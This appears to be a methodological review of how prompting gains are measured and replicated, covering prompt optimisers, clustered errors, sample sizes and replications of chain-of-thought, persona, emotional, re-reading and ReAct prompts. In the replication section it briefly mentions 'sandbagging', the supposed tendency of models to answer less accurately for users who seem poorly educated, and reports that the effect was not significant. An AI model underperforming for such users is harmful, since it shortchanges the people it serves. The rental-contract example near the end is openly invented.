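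Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, use a method that allows for the resemblance. They redraw the test questions at random 4,000 times, using the same draw for every prompt. They subtract each prompt's observed gain, so that no prompt has any real advantage, and record the largest gain in each draw. In one experiment, they compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments about eight groups of people, and scored each prompt on the group where it did worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that the best of 36 would gain on average by chance alone.

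Scoring by the worst group increased the effect of chance, because the worst group in a sample is worst partly by chance. On each of the three benchmarks, the gain expected by chance was about three times as large for the worst group as for the whole test.

### Small validation sets

Hu and Tang measured selection bias by having small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The models kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed validation set, and Hu and Tang checked the result on 600 separate questions. The final validation score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 validation questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

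They found the same problem in GEPA's validation scores. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, GEPA's prompt gained 18.8 points on the 16 validation questions but only 1.2 on the separate questions. Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published gains on separate test sets, so those gains do not contain this bias. *SPLICE* (2026), another optimiser's own report, gives a similar example from sentiment classification. The leading prompt raised the validation score from 54.0 to 59.9, but the test score only from 56.2 to 56.3.

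Stricter rules for accepting a prompt rewrite did not help Hu and Tang's models. On one task, requiring a significant McNemar test at each step lost much of the real improvement. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 questions the search had never used was simpler and removed the average bias. However, a typical estimate was still off by 5.7 points, an error as large as many of the gains researchers want to measure.

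### GEPA and SkillOpt on two more models

Giummarra and colleagues tested whether the large gains reported for GEPA would recur on two open models that reason before answering, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They also tested SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice that accompanies the prompt and keeps an edit only if the validation score rises. Each model answered the same 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition problems from MATH-500 under four conditions:

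- a one-line prompt, which for maths asked the model to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box
- the prompt that GEPA developed from that line
- the one-line prompt together with SkillOpt's document
- a longer prompt written by hand

The optimisers used separate training and validation questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the revisions. The HotpotQA scores below measure word overlap with the reference answer, and the MATH-500 scores are the share of exact matches.

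| Benchmark and model | One line | GEPA | SkillOpt | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.868 |

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 carried over to the test questions with both models. With DeepSeek, its prompt solved 18 problems that the one-line prompt missed and failed on 4 that the one-line prompt solved (p = 0.004). With Qwen, the counts were 22 and 3 (p = 0.0002). Both results remain significant after Holm's correction for the eight comparisons between an optimiser and the one-line prompt. The correction raises the p-value for SkillOpt's 3.6-point gain with Qwen from 0.046 to 0.19, so that gain is no longer significant.

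On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. With Qwen, GEPA found no better prompt and returned the original, so all 500 answers were identical to the original prompt's answers. SkillOpt made both models significantly worse. With DeepSeek, it accepted one of 20 edits, and that edit favoured complete phrases such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" over "8,211". Longer answers usually overlap less with a short reference answer.

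The DeepSeek searches show how well the luck expected from selection predicts such failures. The table gives points on each optimiser's validation measure. GEPA's measure also included credit for format and completed requests.

| DeepSeek search | Candidates | Validation questions | Median gain from luck alone | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
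| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

The only validation gain larger than luck would typically produce was also the only one that transferred.

SkillOpt's search with Qwen on HotpotQA is harder to explain. The validation score rose by 15.6 points, from 0.620 to 0.776, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. Selection alone is unlikely to explain this, because the search started at 0.620 on the validation questions, while the one-line prompt scored 0.822 on the test questions. Both sets came from the same shuffled pool, so a 20-point gap is far too large to be chance. The validation runs probably differed from the test in some other way, and the accepted edit may have fixed a problem that the test did not have.

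### Content, answer form and completed requests

A gain that transfers may still have little to do with solving problems better. Giummarra and colleagues separate three possible sources of a gain. The model may get more problems right when it gives a usable answer (content). It may more often finish its answer and write it in a way the scorer accepts (answer form). Or the server may return a response to more of the requests (completed requests), which raises the score because a failed request scores zero.

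The audit covered the 18 MATH-500 problems on which DeepSeek was marked wrong under the one-line prompt but correct under GEPA's prompt. In 12 of them, the model had used up its 4,096-token limit under the one-line prompt and returned no visible answer. In the other six, its answer had been equivalent to the reference but in a different form, such as 106 instead of 106°. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the boxed answer and described the expected notation. The audit found no case where the prompt had corrected a mathematical mistake.

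DeepSeek's gain of 5.6 points is therefore statistically significant, but it mainly reflects changes in the form of its answers. A more tolerant scorer would have accepted the six equivalent answers without a new prompt. A higher token limit might have let the model answer many of the other 12 questions correctly, but nobody can check whether it was heading towards the right answers because its reasoning was not saved.

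With Qwen, one request timed out under each of the two prompts, so the gain of 7.6 points is not due to a difference in the number of completed requests. Giummarra and colleagues describe it as a gain in correctness among completed responses. It could still reflect better content, better answer form or both, because GEPA's prompt for Qwen also contained many formatting rules and the paper has no similar audit of the 22 recovered problems.

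Whether requests completed mattered more in an earlier Qwen run, in which 40 of the 250 MATH-500 requests failed under the one-line prompt and between 24 and 30 failed under the others. SkillOpt appeared to gain 6.0 points in that run and GEPA 4.8. In the repeat, SkillOpt gained 3.6 points and GEPA 7.6. The repeat also included new searches that produced different prompts, so server failures are only one possible cause of the reversal. Giummarra and colleagues chose the repeat as their main result after seeing both, on the grounds that it ran without interruption.

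### Related questions and repeated draws

The formulas above treat test questions as independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into several languages. A prompt that misleads the model about a passage may cost it all the questions on that passage, so 100 questions about ten passages carry less information than 100 about different ones. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

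clustered standard error = (1/n) · √[Σ_c (Σ_i (d_i − gain))²]

Here d_i is the difference between the prompts on question i, the inner sum runs over the questions in cluster c, and the outer sum runs over the clusters. The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading benchmark, it raised the standard error of Anthropic models' scores from 0.44 to 1.34.

Paraphrases of a question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions together with all their paraphrases, and cites an estimate that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) has routines for paired and clustered comparisons and for multiple tests.

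None of this accounts for the choice of demonstrations. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of tracing links between software requirements, drew five random sets of demonstrations and ran each five times. Some sets did better than the zero-shot prompt and others did worse. Running two instructions with one matched set compares them fairly only for that set. To find out whether the gain is more general, researchers can repeat the comparison with several sets and report the average and spread of the gains. The test questions stay the same, so five sets tested on 200 letters still provide only 200 independent letters.

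An optimiser's search also adds variation, because a second search may produce a different prompt. Giummarra and colleagues' p-values for GEPA on MATH-500 apply to the particular prompts it found, each from a single search. Mitra and Mahmud's main hearsay run with GPT-4o mini lost 2.0 points on the test. When they repeated the later rounds five times from the same first rewrite, the average loss was 5.3 points. Supporting a claim about an optimiser requires several searches with different random seeds, each counted as one observation.

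### How many questions a 3-point gain needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a true gain of δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / δ²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the gain at 80%, and v is the variance of the question-by-question differences. In Miller's example v is 1/9, and a gain of 3 points (δ = 0.03) requires about 969 questions. That value of v assumes scores without any randomness in the answers. For answers marked right or wrong, v is the churn rate minus δ², so the requirement depends mainly on churn:

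| Share of questions that change result | Questions needed to detect a 3-point gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 30% | 2,610 |

GEPA's prompts changed 9–10% of results on MATH-500. When 10% of results change, a test of 250 problems can reliably detect a gain of about 5.5 points, but would often miss a 3-point gain. With 49 hearsay questions and 27% of results changing, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 19 points. Running several tests increases the number of questions needed. With eight tests and 10% of results changing, a 3-point gain needs about 1,400 questions to pass the strictest step of Holm's correction.

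Researchers who can't get more questions can ask each one several times and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a difference of about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging reduces only the randomness in the model's answers, so some uncertainty remains about how the prompts would compare on other questions.

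## Which published prompting gains have been reproduced

The argument's fifth premise is that the gain also appears on models and test items other than those that first showed it. Researchers check this by repeating a published comparison on other models or questions. Some well-known gains have shrunk or disappeared in such tests, while others have been reproduced. A replication can also miss a real gain, so its design needs as much scrutiny as the original's.

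### Five published effects on six models

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to reproduce five published effects in June 2024:

- Zero-shot chain-of-thought adds "Let's think step by step".
- ExpertPrompting tells the model that it is an expert in the subject.
- EmotionPrompting adds an appeal such as "This is very important to my career".
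- Re-reading repeats the question.
- Sandbagging is a supposed weakness rather than a method. Models are said to answer less accurately when the user seems poorly educated.

The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 on 150 questions from each of five benchmarks. The questions were picked by hand because many benchmark items contain mistakes.

Most of the effects did not reappear. Averaged over all models and questions, chain-of-thought changed accuracy by 0 points, and the expert role and emotional appeal added about 1 point or less. Accuracy fell by about 1 point when the prompt described the user as either well or poorly educated. None of these average changes differed significantly from zero. The largest single effect of chain-of-thought was a loss of 11.3 points for the larger Llama 3 on StrategyQA. That result was significant on its own,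 but one like it could easily occur by chance among 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

Re-reading was the exception, significantly improving both Llama 3 models. The reported test statistics imply gains of roughly 8 to 11 points, which are unlikely to be due to chance even after correcting for the number of tests. The best of the other models, Claude 3 Opus, gained 2 points, which was not significant.

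### The smallest difference the study could detect

Vaugrante and colleagues used unpaired chi-squared tests, although both prompts in each comparison received the same questions. For such a test, the smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection is about

2.8 · √[2a(1 − a) / n]

where a is the accuracy and n is the number of answers under each prompt. If 75% of answers are correct, the formula gives:

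| Comparison | Answers under each prompt | Smallest reliably detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one benchmark | 150 | 14.0 points |
| One model, all benchmarks | 750 | 6.3 points |
| All models, one benchmark | 900 | 5.7 points |
| All models, all benchmarks | 4,500 | 2.6 points |

These figures are approximate, partly because six models' answers to the same question are not independent. If 10% of results changed between prompts, a paired test could have reliably detected a difference of 7 points with 150 questions and 3.2 points with 750.

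The answer format may also have reduced the effect of chain-of-thought. Every prompt, including the baseline, asked the model to write its final answer after a marker, so it could write out its working first. The expected answers were a few words at most, but GPT-4o's replies averaged 531 characters under the baseline prompt and 931 under the chain-of-thought prompt. Some of the extra text in the baseline replies was probably reasoning. The format can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often gave short baseline replies and did not gain significantly from chain-of-thought either.

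The 95% interval for chain-of-thought's average effect runs from about -2 to +2 points. For these models and questions, that rules out an average gain anywhere near the 30 points that Kojima and colleagues found on GSM8K in 2022, but not a gain of 10 points for one model on one benchmark. The questions also differed from those in the original study, since only one of the five benchmarks, NumGLUE, focuses on arithmetic. Chain-of-thought helped most there, by an average of 2.8 points.

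Vaugrante and colleagues set out to show that the original claims were wrong or did not generalise. A non-significant result does not establish either unless the test could have detected a gain of the claimed size.

### Four reasons a gain disappears

A published gain may fail to reappear for four reasons, each of which calls for different evidence:

| Reason | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The gain was never there | A fair reanalysis of the original results removes it, or a large enough test under the original conditions finds nothing |
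| It was specific to the test items | The same model gains on the original kind of question but not on others |
| Newer models do the same thing unprompted | Their baseline answers already show the behaviour, and the gain returns when the baseline prevents it |
| The replication could not have detected it | The interval around the new result includes the original gain |

Several reasons can apply to one method, and a method they apply to can still partly succeed. For example, GEPA's gains recurred on MATH-500 but not on HotpotQA.

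A scoring error can keep a replication from detecting a gain, no matter how many questions the replication uses. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested analogical prompting in which the model writes and solves three problems before answering the test question, so each response contains four answers in the same format. Scoring the last answer gave 53.0% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for a prompt that asked only for the answer. Scoring the first answer gave 22.5%. A replication that scored the first answer would have reported a loss of about 26 points instead of a gain of nearly 5.

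### Emotional appeals and expert roles

The paper that introduced EmotionPrompting reported a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues found that this figure came from choosing the best of 11 emotional phrases. When they averaged the paper's own results over all the phrases, the relative improvement was 4.42% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, and 2.58% across all the benchmarks.

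A gain can also sound much larger than it is when it is reported as a relative improvement. A score that rises from 2.0% to 4.3% has improved by 115%, but by only 2.3 percentage points. For a model that starts at 75%, a relative improvement of 2.58% is about 2 points.

The headline gain was therefore never a typical effect of emotional appeals. The small average gain is harder to judge. Even with all its results combined, Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment could reliably detect only differences of 2.6 points or more, so emotional phrases may add a point or two, or nothing.

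The evidence on expert roles is also mostly negative, but the original claim was about preference rather than accuracy. A model judge had preferred GPT-4's answers with ExpertPrompting 48.5% of the time. Vaugrante and colleagues measured accuracy and found a non-significant rise of 1 point. An expert role could make an answer clearer or more detailed without making it more accurate. It could also make the answer longer, which would appeal to a judge that prefers long answers.

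Later work supports the finding on accuracy. Preet and colleagues tested a prompt to think step by step with and without the words "as a reliability engineer". Models that did not already reason before answering scored 52.7% without the role and 52.5% with it. This is a weak test of expertise, because the role suits the benchmark about industrial sensors but not those about medicine or physics. Ariel and colleagues cite a broader 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found no significant effect of personas in most cases across six models.

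Personas can still change individual answers. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that models are highly sensitive to irrelevant details in a persona.

### Step-by-step prompts on newer models

Chain-of-thought prompting has the longest replication record. A July 2026 study by Preet and colleagues is one of the best controlled tests. They ran eight prompts on ten multiple-choice benchmarks with about 4,300 questions, and scored every prompt the same way. Eight of the model configurations ran without built-in reasoning, and four reasoned before answering. The table compares the study's results for "think step by step" with other tests of zero-shot chain-of-thought.

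| Test | Models | Baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues, 2022, GSM8K | text-davinci-002 | A short cue for the answer | 30.3 |
| Vaugrante and colleagues, 2024, five benchmarks | Six models | A reply of any length, ending with the answer | 0 |
| Preet and colleagues, 2026, ten benchmarks | Eight configurations without built-in reasoning | The answer letter only | 4.4 |
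| Preet and colleagues, 2026, ten benchmarks | Four configurations with built-in reasoning | The answer letter only | −0.1 |
| Ariel and colleagues, 2026, MATH-500 | Qwen4-Max, built-in reasoning off | A request for the answer only | 2.7 |
| Ariel and colleagues, 2026, MATH-500 | Qwen4-Max, built-in reasoning off | The same request, with the reply cut short | 16.0 |

The tests used different questions, so the table does not show a single decline over time. Preet and colleagues cite an analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which found that chain-of-thought mainly helps with mathematical and symbolic tasks. Part of the difference between a large gain on GSM8K and a small one on general knowledge therefore comes from the type of question.

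The gain did reproduce on the models without built-in reasoning. Accuracy rose in 59 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain was highly significant. Four other prompts that asked for reasoning in different ways raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and the five prompts did not differ significantly. Getting the model to reason mattered, and the more elaborate instructions added little.

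For models with built-in reasoning, the reported p-value implies a 95% interval for the gain of about −1.1 to 0.8 points, if we treat each combination of model and benchmark as independent. The test could therefore have detected a small effect, and a gain of even 2 points is unlikely for these models on these benchmarks.

The second *Prompting Science* report (2025), part of a Wharton School series, had similar results. According to Ariel and colleagues, it found that chain-of-thought helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models.

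These results mean the added sentence has lost much of its value, but written reasoning still helps. Ariel and colleagues asked 29 open models for only the final answer. On GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of the replies were still longer than 16 tokens, and a model judge found at least one step of reasoning in roughly two-thirds of these long replies. The library's last case, in which a newer model lists the facts without being asked, is therefore common.

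Small changes to the baseline request also changed how much the models reasoned. Every GSM8K reply was long when the request did not mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade working "under any circumstances". When the replies were cut short, accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six versions of the request. A researcher who repeats an old experiment with a slightly different baseline could therefore find a smaller gain even if the model benefits from reasoning as much as before.

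The choice of baseline affects broader claims too. Kojima and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought helps larger models more. Ariel and colleagues tested this on eight series of models, each released in several sizes. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series when the baseline only asked for a direct answer, but in four when the baseline cut the reply short. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with the first baseline and all eight with the second. The claim has not been clearly reproduced or refuted, because the result depends on the benchmark and on what counts as answering directly.

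### Demonstrations that include reasoning

Even if reasoning helps, a model may not need to see examples of it. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without chain-of-thought demonstrations on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison measures what the demonstrations add to those instructions.

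The apparent gain from the demonstrations on GSM8K was an evaluation artefact. The scoring program took the last number in each reply as the answer, which often failed when the model followed the instruction to put its answer in a box. The demonstrations led the models to end with a phrase that the program could read. When Cheng and colleagues made the program read the box, zero-shot accuracy rose above the few-shot scores.

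They then applied the corrected scoring to seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations, including random choice, similarity to the question and complexity. Strong models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, mostly scored the same or lower with demonstrations than with the zero-shot prompt. Demonstrations with better reasoning, taken from DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, usually beat the standard ones but rarely beat the zero-shot prompt.

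Few-shot demonstrations still improved the performance of weaker models, including Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. This suggests that the original few-shot gains were real, but that newer models can produce the same kind of reasoning from an instruction alone.

Cheng and colleagues go further and say that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations. Replacing half of the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5 72B, which supports their claim. But the demonstrations clearly affected how the models ended their answers, so the models did not ignore them completely. Cheng and colleagues also dismiss few-shot leads of about 0.2 points as noise, and equally small zero-shot leads should count as noise too.

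Demonstrations without reasoning can lower accuracy. Ariel and colleagues placed five solved GSM8K questions, with answers only, before each test question. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.7 points compared with a zero-shot request for the answer. When they cut replies short under both prompts, the demonstrations raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The demonstrations had reduced the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the models lost the benefit of unprompted reasoning. A replication of few-shot prompting on these models would therefore show either a gain or a loss, depending on the baseline.

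### Reading the question twice

Language models process text from left to right, so they read the start of a prompt before they have seen the end. Repeating the prompt lets them process the second copy with the whole first copy available. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven commercial models in February and March 2025. They asked the models not to reason and counted a result as a win or loss if McNemar's test gave p < 0.1. Repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none.

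Half of those comparisons favoured repetition by design. In 21 of them, the answer options came before the question, so the model first processed the options without the question as context. Another 14 used two tasks invented to show the benefit, one of which was to find the 25th name in a list of 50. With repetition, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on that task rose from 21.3% to 97.3%.

Even if repetition won all 35 of these comparisons, it must have won at least 12 of the other 35, which used standard benchmarks with the question in its usual place. If repetition had no real effect, we would expect at most about two wins there and a similar number of losses. As a control, Leviathan and colleagues also padded the original prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated prompt, and accuracy did not improve.

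Preet and colleagues did not reproduce the gain from repetition. On their eight configurations without built-in reasoning, repetition lowered accuracy by an average of 1.15 points. They describe this drop as non-significant, but their table lists p = 0.017. The implied confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.1 points to a loss of 0.2, so low statistical power does not explain the failure to reproduce the gain. They tested Llama, Mistral and Granite models, whereas Leviathan and colleagues tested Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. The benefit may depend on the model, the order of the question and options, or both.

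Both studies found little benefit from repetition when models reason. When Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition won 5 comparisons, lost 1 and tied 22. They suggest this is because a model often restates the question as it reasons. Preet and colleagues found a non-significant loss of 0.4 points on models with built-in reasoning.

The evidence for re-reading, which repeats the question after a phrase such as "Read the question again", is similarly mixed. Vaugrante and colleagues report that its gain did not replicate on the GPT models, but the original paper's average gain was only 2.7 points on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. With 750 questions per model and an unpaired test, they would usually have missed a gain that small. Claude 3 Opus's 2-point rise is also consistent with a gain of that size. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question neither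 helped nor harmed performance on three question-answering datasets. The gain on Llama 3 remains the best evidence for re-reading, though it comes from one study of two related models.

### Planning problems larger than the examples

A gain can reproduce on questions like the demonstrations but not on harder versions of the same problem. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner rearranges blocks one at a time. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on a table and the goal is a single stack. The demonstrations used 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems used 3 to 20.

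The table shows accuracy on 261 such problems. The general method takes every existing stack apart before building the new one, so it works on any Blocksworld problem. The specific method works only when the blocks start on the table.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
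| General examples, answers only | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| General method, with reasoning | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Specific examples, answers only | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Specific method, with reasoning | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

Adding reasoning to the specific examples raised GPT-4's score by about 50 points, which reproduces the chain-of-thought gain. But accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The method is the same at any height, so a model that had fully learned it should have stayed accurate on taller stacks than it did.

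In Stechly and colleagues' results, the general prompt came close to the most specific one on both GPT models and beat it by 12.6 points on Claude 3 Opus. These results do not support their further conclusion that only the most specific prompt kept anything near the full improvement. The evidence that gains shrink as problems get larger is stronger than the evidence that prompts must be narrowly written.

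They found the same pattern in two of three simpler tasks on GPT-4 Turbo. When the task was to join the last letters of words, chain-of-thought raised accuracy from 10% to about 52%, but the advantage shrank as the lists grew. On long arithmetic expressions, accuracy rose from 24% to 56%, and that advantage shrank too. The model got every single-digit calculation right when it was given separately, so the errors were not just due to poor arithmetic. The model could still have lost its place in a long expression.

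The zero-shot gain in arithmetic disappeared when the prompt included an explanation that every intermediate result was a single digit. With that explanation, the direct prompt scored 45.6% and "Let's think step by step" scored 42.8%. Worked demonstrations still raised the score to 69.3%. Researchers who included the explanation in a replication would have concluded that the step-by-step phrase was useless.

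Performance on the third task did generalise. The model had to track whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people either flipped it or left it alone. With chain-of-thought demonstrations published in 2022, accuracy was perfect for up to four steps, the most the original experiments had tested, and stayed above 90% until problems reached 31 steps. With chain-of-thought, even a model from 2024 can therefore apply a simple procedure to problems much longer than the examples. None of these results show how far newer models that reason before answering can generalise.

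### Agents that need an example of the same task

ReAct prompts agents, which act in an environment over many steps, with demonstrations that mix actions and written thoughts about what to do next. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) examined what ReAct's success depends on, using AlfWorld, a text-based household in which an agent finds, moves, cleans, heats or cools objects. The original prompts gave the agent two demonstrations of the same type of task it was tested on.

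The table shows success rates in percent.

| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced with uninformative text | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
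| One from each of the six types | 32.0 | Too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that neither mixing thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. The GPT results fit this, since moving the thoughts to the start helped and uninformative text did no clear harm. But the same uninformative text cut the successes of Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the four models, from 34 to 18 out of 60. That drop is unlikely to be chance, so the content of the thoughts did seem to matter for this model. None of the variations simply removed the thoughts, so the experiment doesn't directly retest ReAct's advantage over acting without them.

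The sharp drop in success when both demonstrations came from another type of task is much clearer. Missing information may explain part of it, because an example of putting an object somewhere may not show the command for heating it, but it can't explain every failure. Heating an object in a microwave includes picking it up and putting it down, yet when GPT-3.5 Instruct received heating examples for a task that only required placing an object, its success rate fell from 18% to 0. Given examples of placing one object, it succeeded at placing two objects in 9% of attempts, compared with 52% when the examples matched the task.

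In the last row, three models given one example of each type, with the matching one placed last, performed about as well as with two matching examples. This suggests that an agent facing several known task types can use a single set of demonstrations, but a success rate measured with matching examples is a poor guide to how it will handle a type the set leaves out.

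## A complete matched-example test, worked through with numbers

One experiment can combine most of the controls. The example below tests a method called clause-first prompting. The method and all the figures are invented. A model reads a passage from a rental contract and must say whether the tenant may do something, such as keep a dog, by answering Allowed, Forbidden or Not stated.

The old instruction only asks for one of these answers. The new one tells the model to first quote the clause that decides the answer. The method also adds eight demonstrations, each with a passage, a question, the quoted clause and the right answer. Its developers report that accuracy rose 9 points, from 68% to 77%, and attribute the gain to the new instruction.

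### The six conditions

| Condition | Instruction | Demonstrations | Answers per test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Old | None | 9, averaged |
| Baseline with demonstrations | Old | Eight | 10, one per draw |
| Instruction alone | New | None | 9, averaged |
| Full method | New | Eight | 10, one per draw |
| Shuffled labels | New | The same eight, with their answers shuffled | 10, one per draw |
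| Equal-cost baseline | Old | None | Majority vote over the baseline's 9 |

The testers draw ten random sets of eight demonstrations from a pool of labelled questions and fix the order within each set. All three conditions with demonstrations use the same ten sets. The full method uses about 3,060 input and output tokens per question and the baseline uses 340, so nine baseline answers use about as many tokens as one answer from the full method.

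The test has 400 questions, each from a different contract. No contract, landlord or standard template appears in both the test and the pool. A single scoring program accepts an answer in any reasonable form and counts a missing answer as wrong. People check a sample of the program's decisions without knowing which condition produced each answer.

Before the first run, the testers write down their main comparison: the full method's score minus the score of the baseline with demonstrations. This is the fairest test of the inventors' claim about the instruction. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends this kind of preregistration. Marchenko and Somov preregistered 18 predictions for their follow-up studies of prompt optimisation. Five held, four held in part and nine failed. In one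 case, recalculating the threshold after seeing the result would have turned a failure into a success.

### Splitting the 9 points

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.0% |
| Baseline with demonstrations | 75.0% |
| Instruction alone | 73.0% |
| Full method | 77.0% |
| Shuffled labels | 76.0% |
| Equal-cost baseline | 70.0% |

The first four scores give the effects:

instruction effect without demonstrations = 73.0 − 68.0 = 5.0

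instruction effect with demonstrations = 77.0 − 75.0 = 2.0

demonstration effect under the old instruction = 75.0 − 68.0 = 7.0

demonstration effect under the new instruction = 77.0 − 73.0 = 4.0

interaction = 2.0 − 5.0 = −3.0

When the instruction comes first, it adds 5 points and the demonstrations add 4. When the demonstrations come first, they add 7 points and the instruction adds 2. The total is 9 either way, but 3 of those points go to whichever change comes first. So the instruction supplied 2 points that the demonstrations could not, the demonstrations supplied 4 that the instruction could not, and either could have supplied the other 3. This overlap makes sense because the demonstrations also show the model how to quote a clause. Splitting it evenly would give the instruction 3.5 points and the demonstrations 5.5, but an even split is only an accounting convention.

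Under the new instruction, the demonstrations added 4 points. Shuffling their labels removed 1 of those points, so the other 3 did not depend on correct labels. This split applies only to the new instruction, since nobody shuffled the labels under the old one.

Voting raised the baseline by 2 points, so the full method's lead is 7 points rather than 9 when both use the same number of tokens. Voting is a different way to use those tokens and may correct different questions, so its 2-point gain is not a component of the 9.

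### An interval that covers both questions and draws

The main comparison gives 2.0 points, but the result varies widely between draws:

| Draw | Baseline with demonstrations | Full method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.00 | 76.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 77.00 | 76.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 74.00 | 77.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 77.50 | 78.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 71.25 | 75.50 | 4.25 |
| 6 | 79.25 | 77.50 | −1.75 |
| 7 | 76.00 | 78.50 | 2.50 |
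| 8 | 74.75 | 75.75 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 72.00 | 77.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 77.25 | 78.25 | 1.00 |

Testers who used only the first draw would have reported a gain of 5.5 points, and those who used only the sixth would have reported a loss of 1.75. The instruction seems to help most when the demonstrations are poor. Part of that pattern could be chance, because a baseline score that happens to be low also makes the measured gain larger. To check, the testers could rank the draws on half the questions and measure the instruction's effect on the other half.

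The interval has to allow for other questions and other draws. For each question, the testers average the difference over the ten draws. The standard deviation of these 400 averages is 18 points. The standard deviation of the ten differences in the table is 2.47 points. Then

standard error = √(18² / 400 + 2.47² / 10) = √(0.90² + 0.78²) ≈ 1.19

With only ten draws, 2.26 is a safer multiplier than the usual 1.96. The 95% interval is 2.0 ± 2.7, or −0.7 to 4.7 points. The calculation counts some of the noise twice, so the interval is slightly too wide.

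Ignoring the variation between draws would give an interval from 0.2 to 3.8, which excludes zero but applies only to these ten sets of demonstrations. Treating the 4,000 pairs of answers as independent would be worse. If 9% of results change between the two conditions, the interval would then run from 1.1 to 2.9.

This approach comes from generalisability theory, a branch of measurement theory that asks how far a score would hold under other acceptable conditions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to questions and prompt wordings, using a mixed model, a regression that estimates each source of variation separately. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistics program R, the equivalent model here is

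difference ~ 1 + (1 | question) + (1 | draw)

The model under test stays fixed, so the interval does not apply to other models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the theory, advises treating models as a random sample too if the conclusion is meant to hold for capable models in general.

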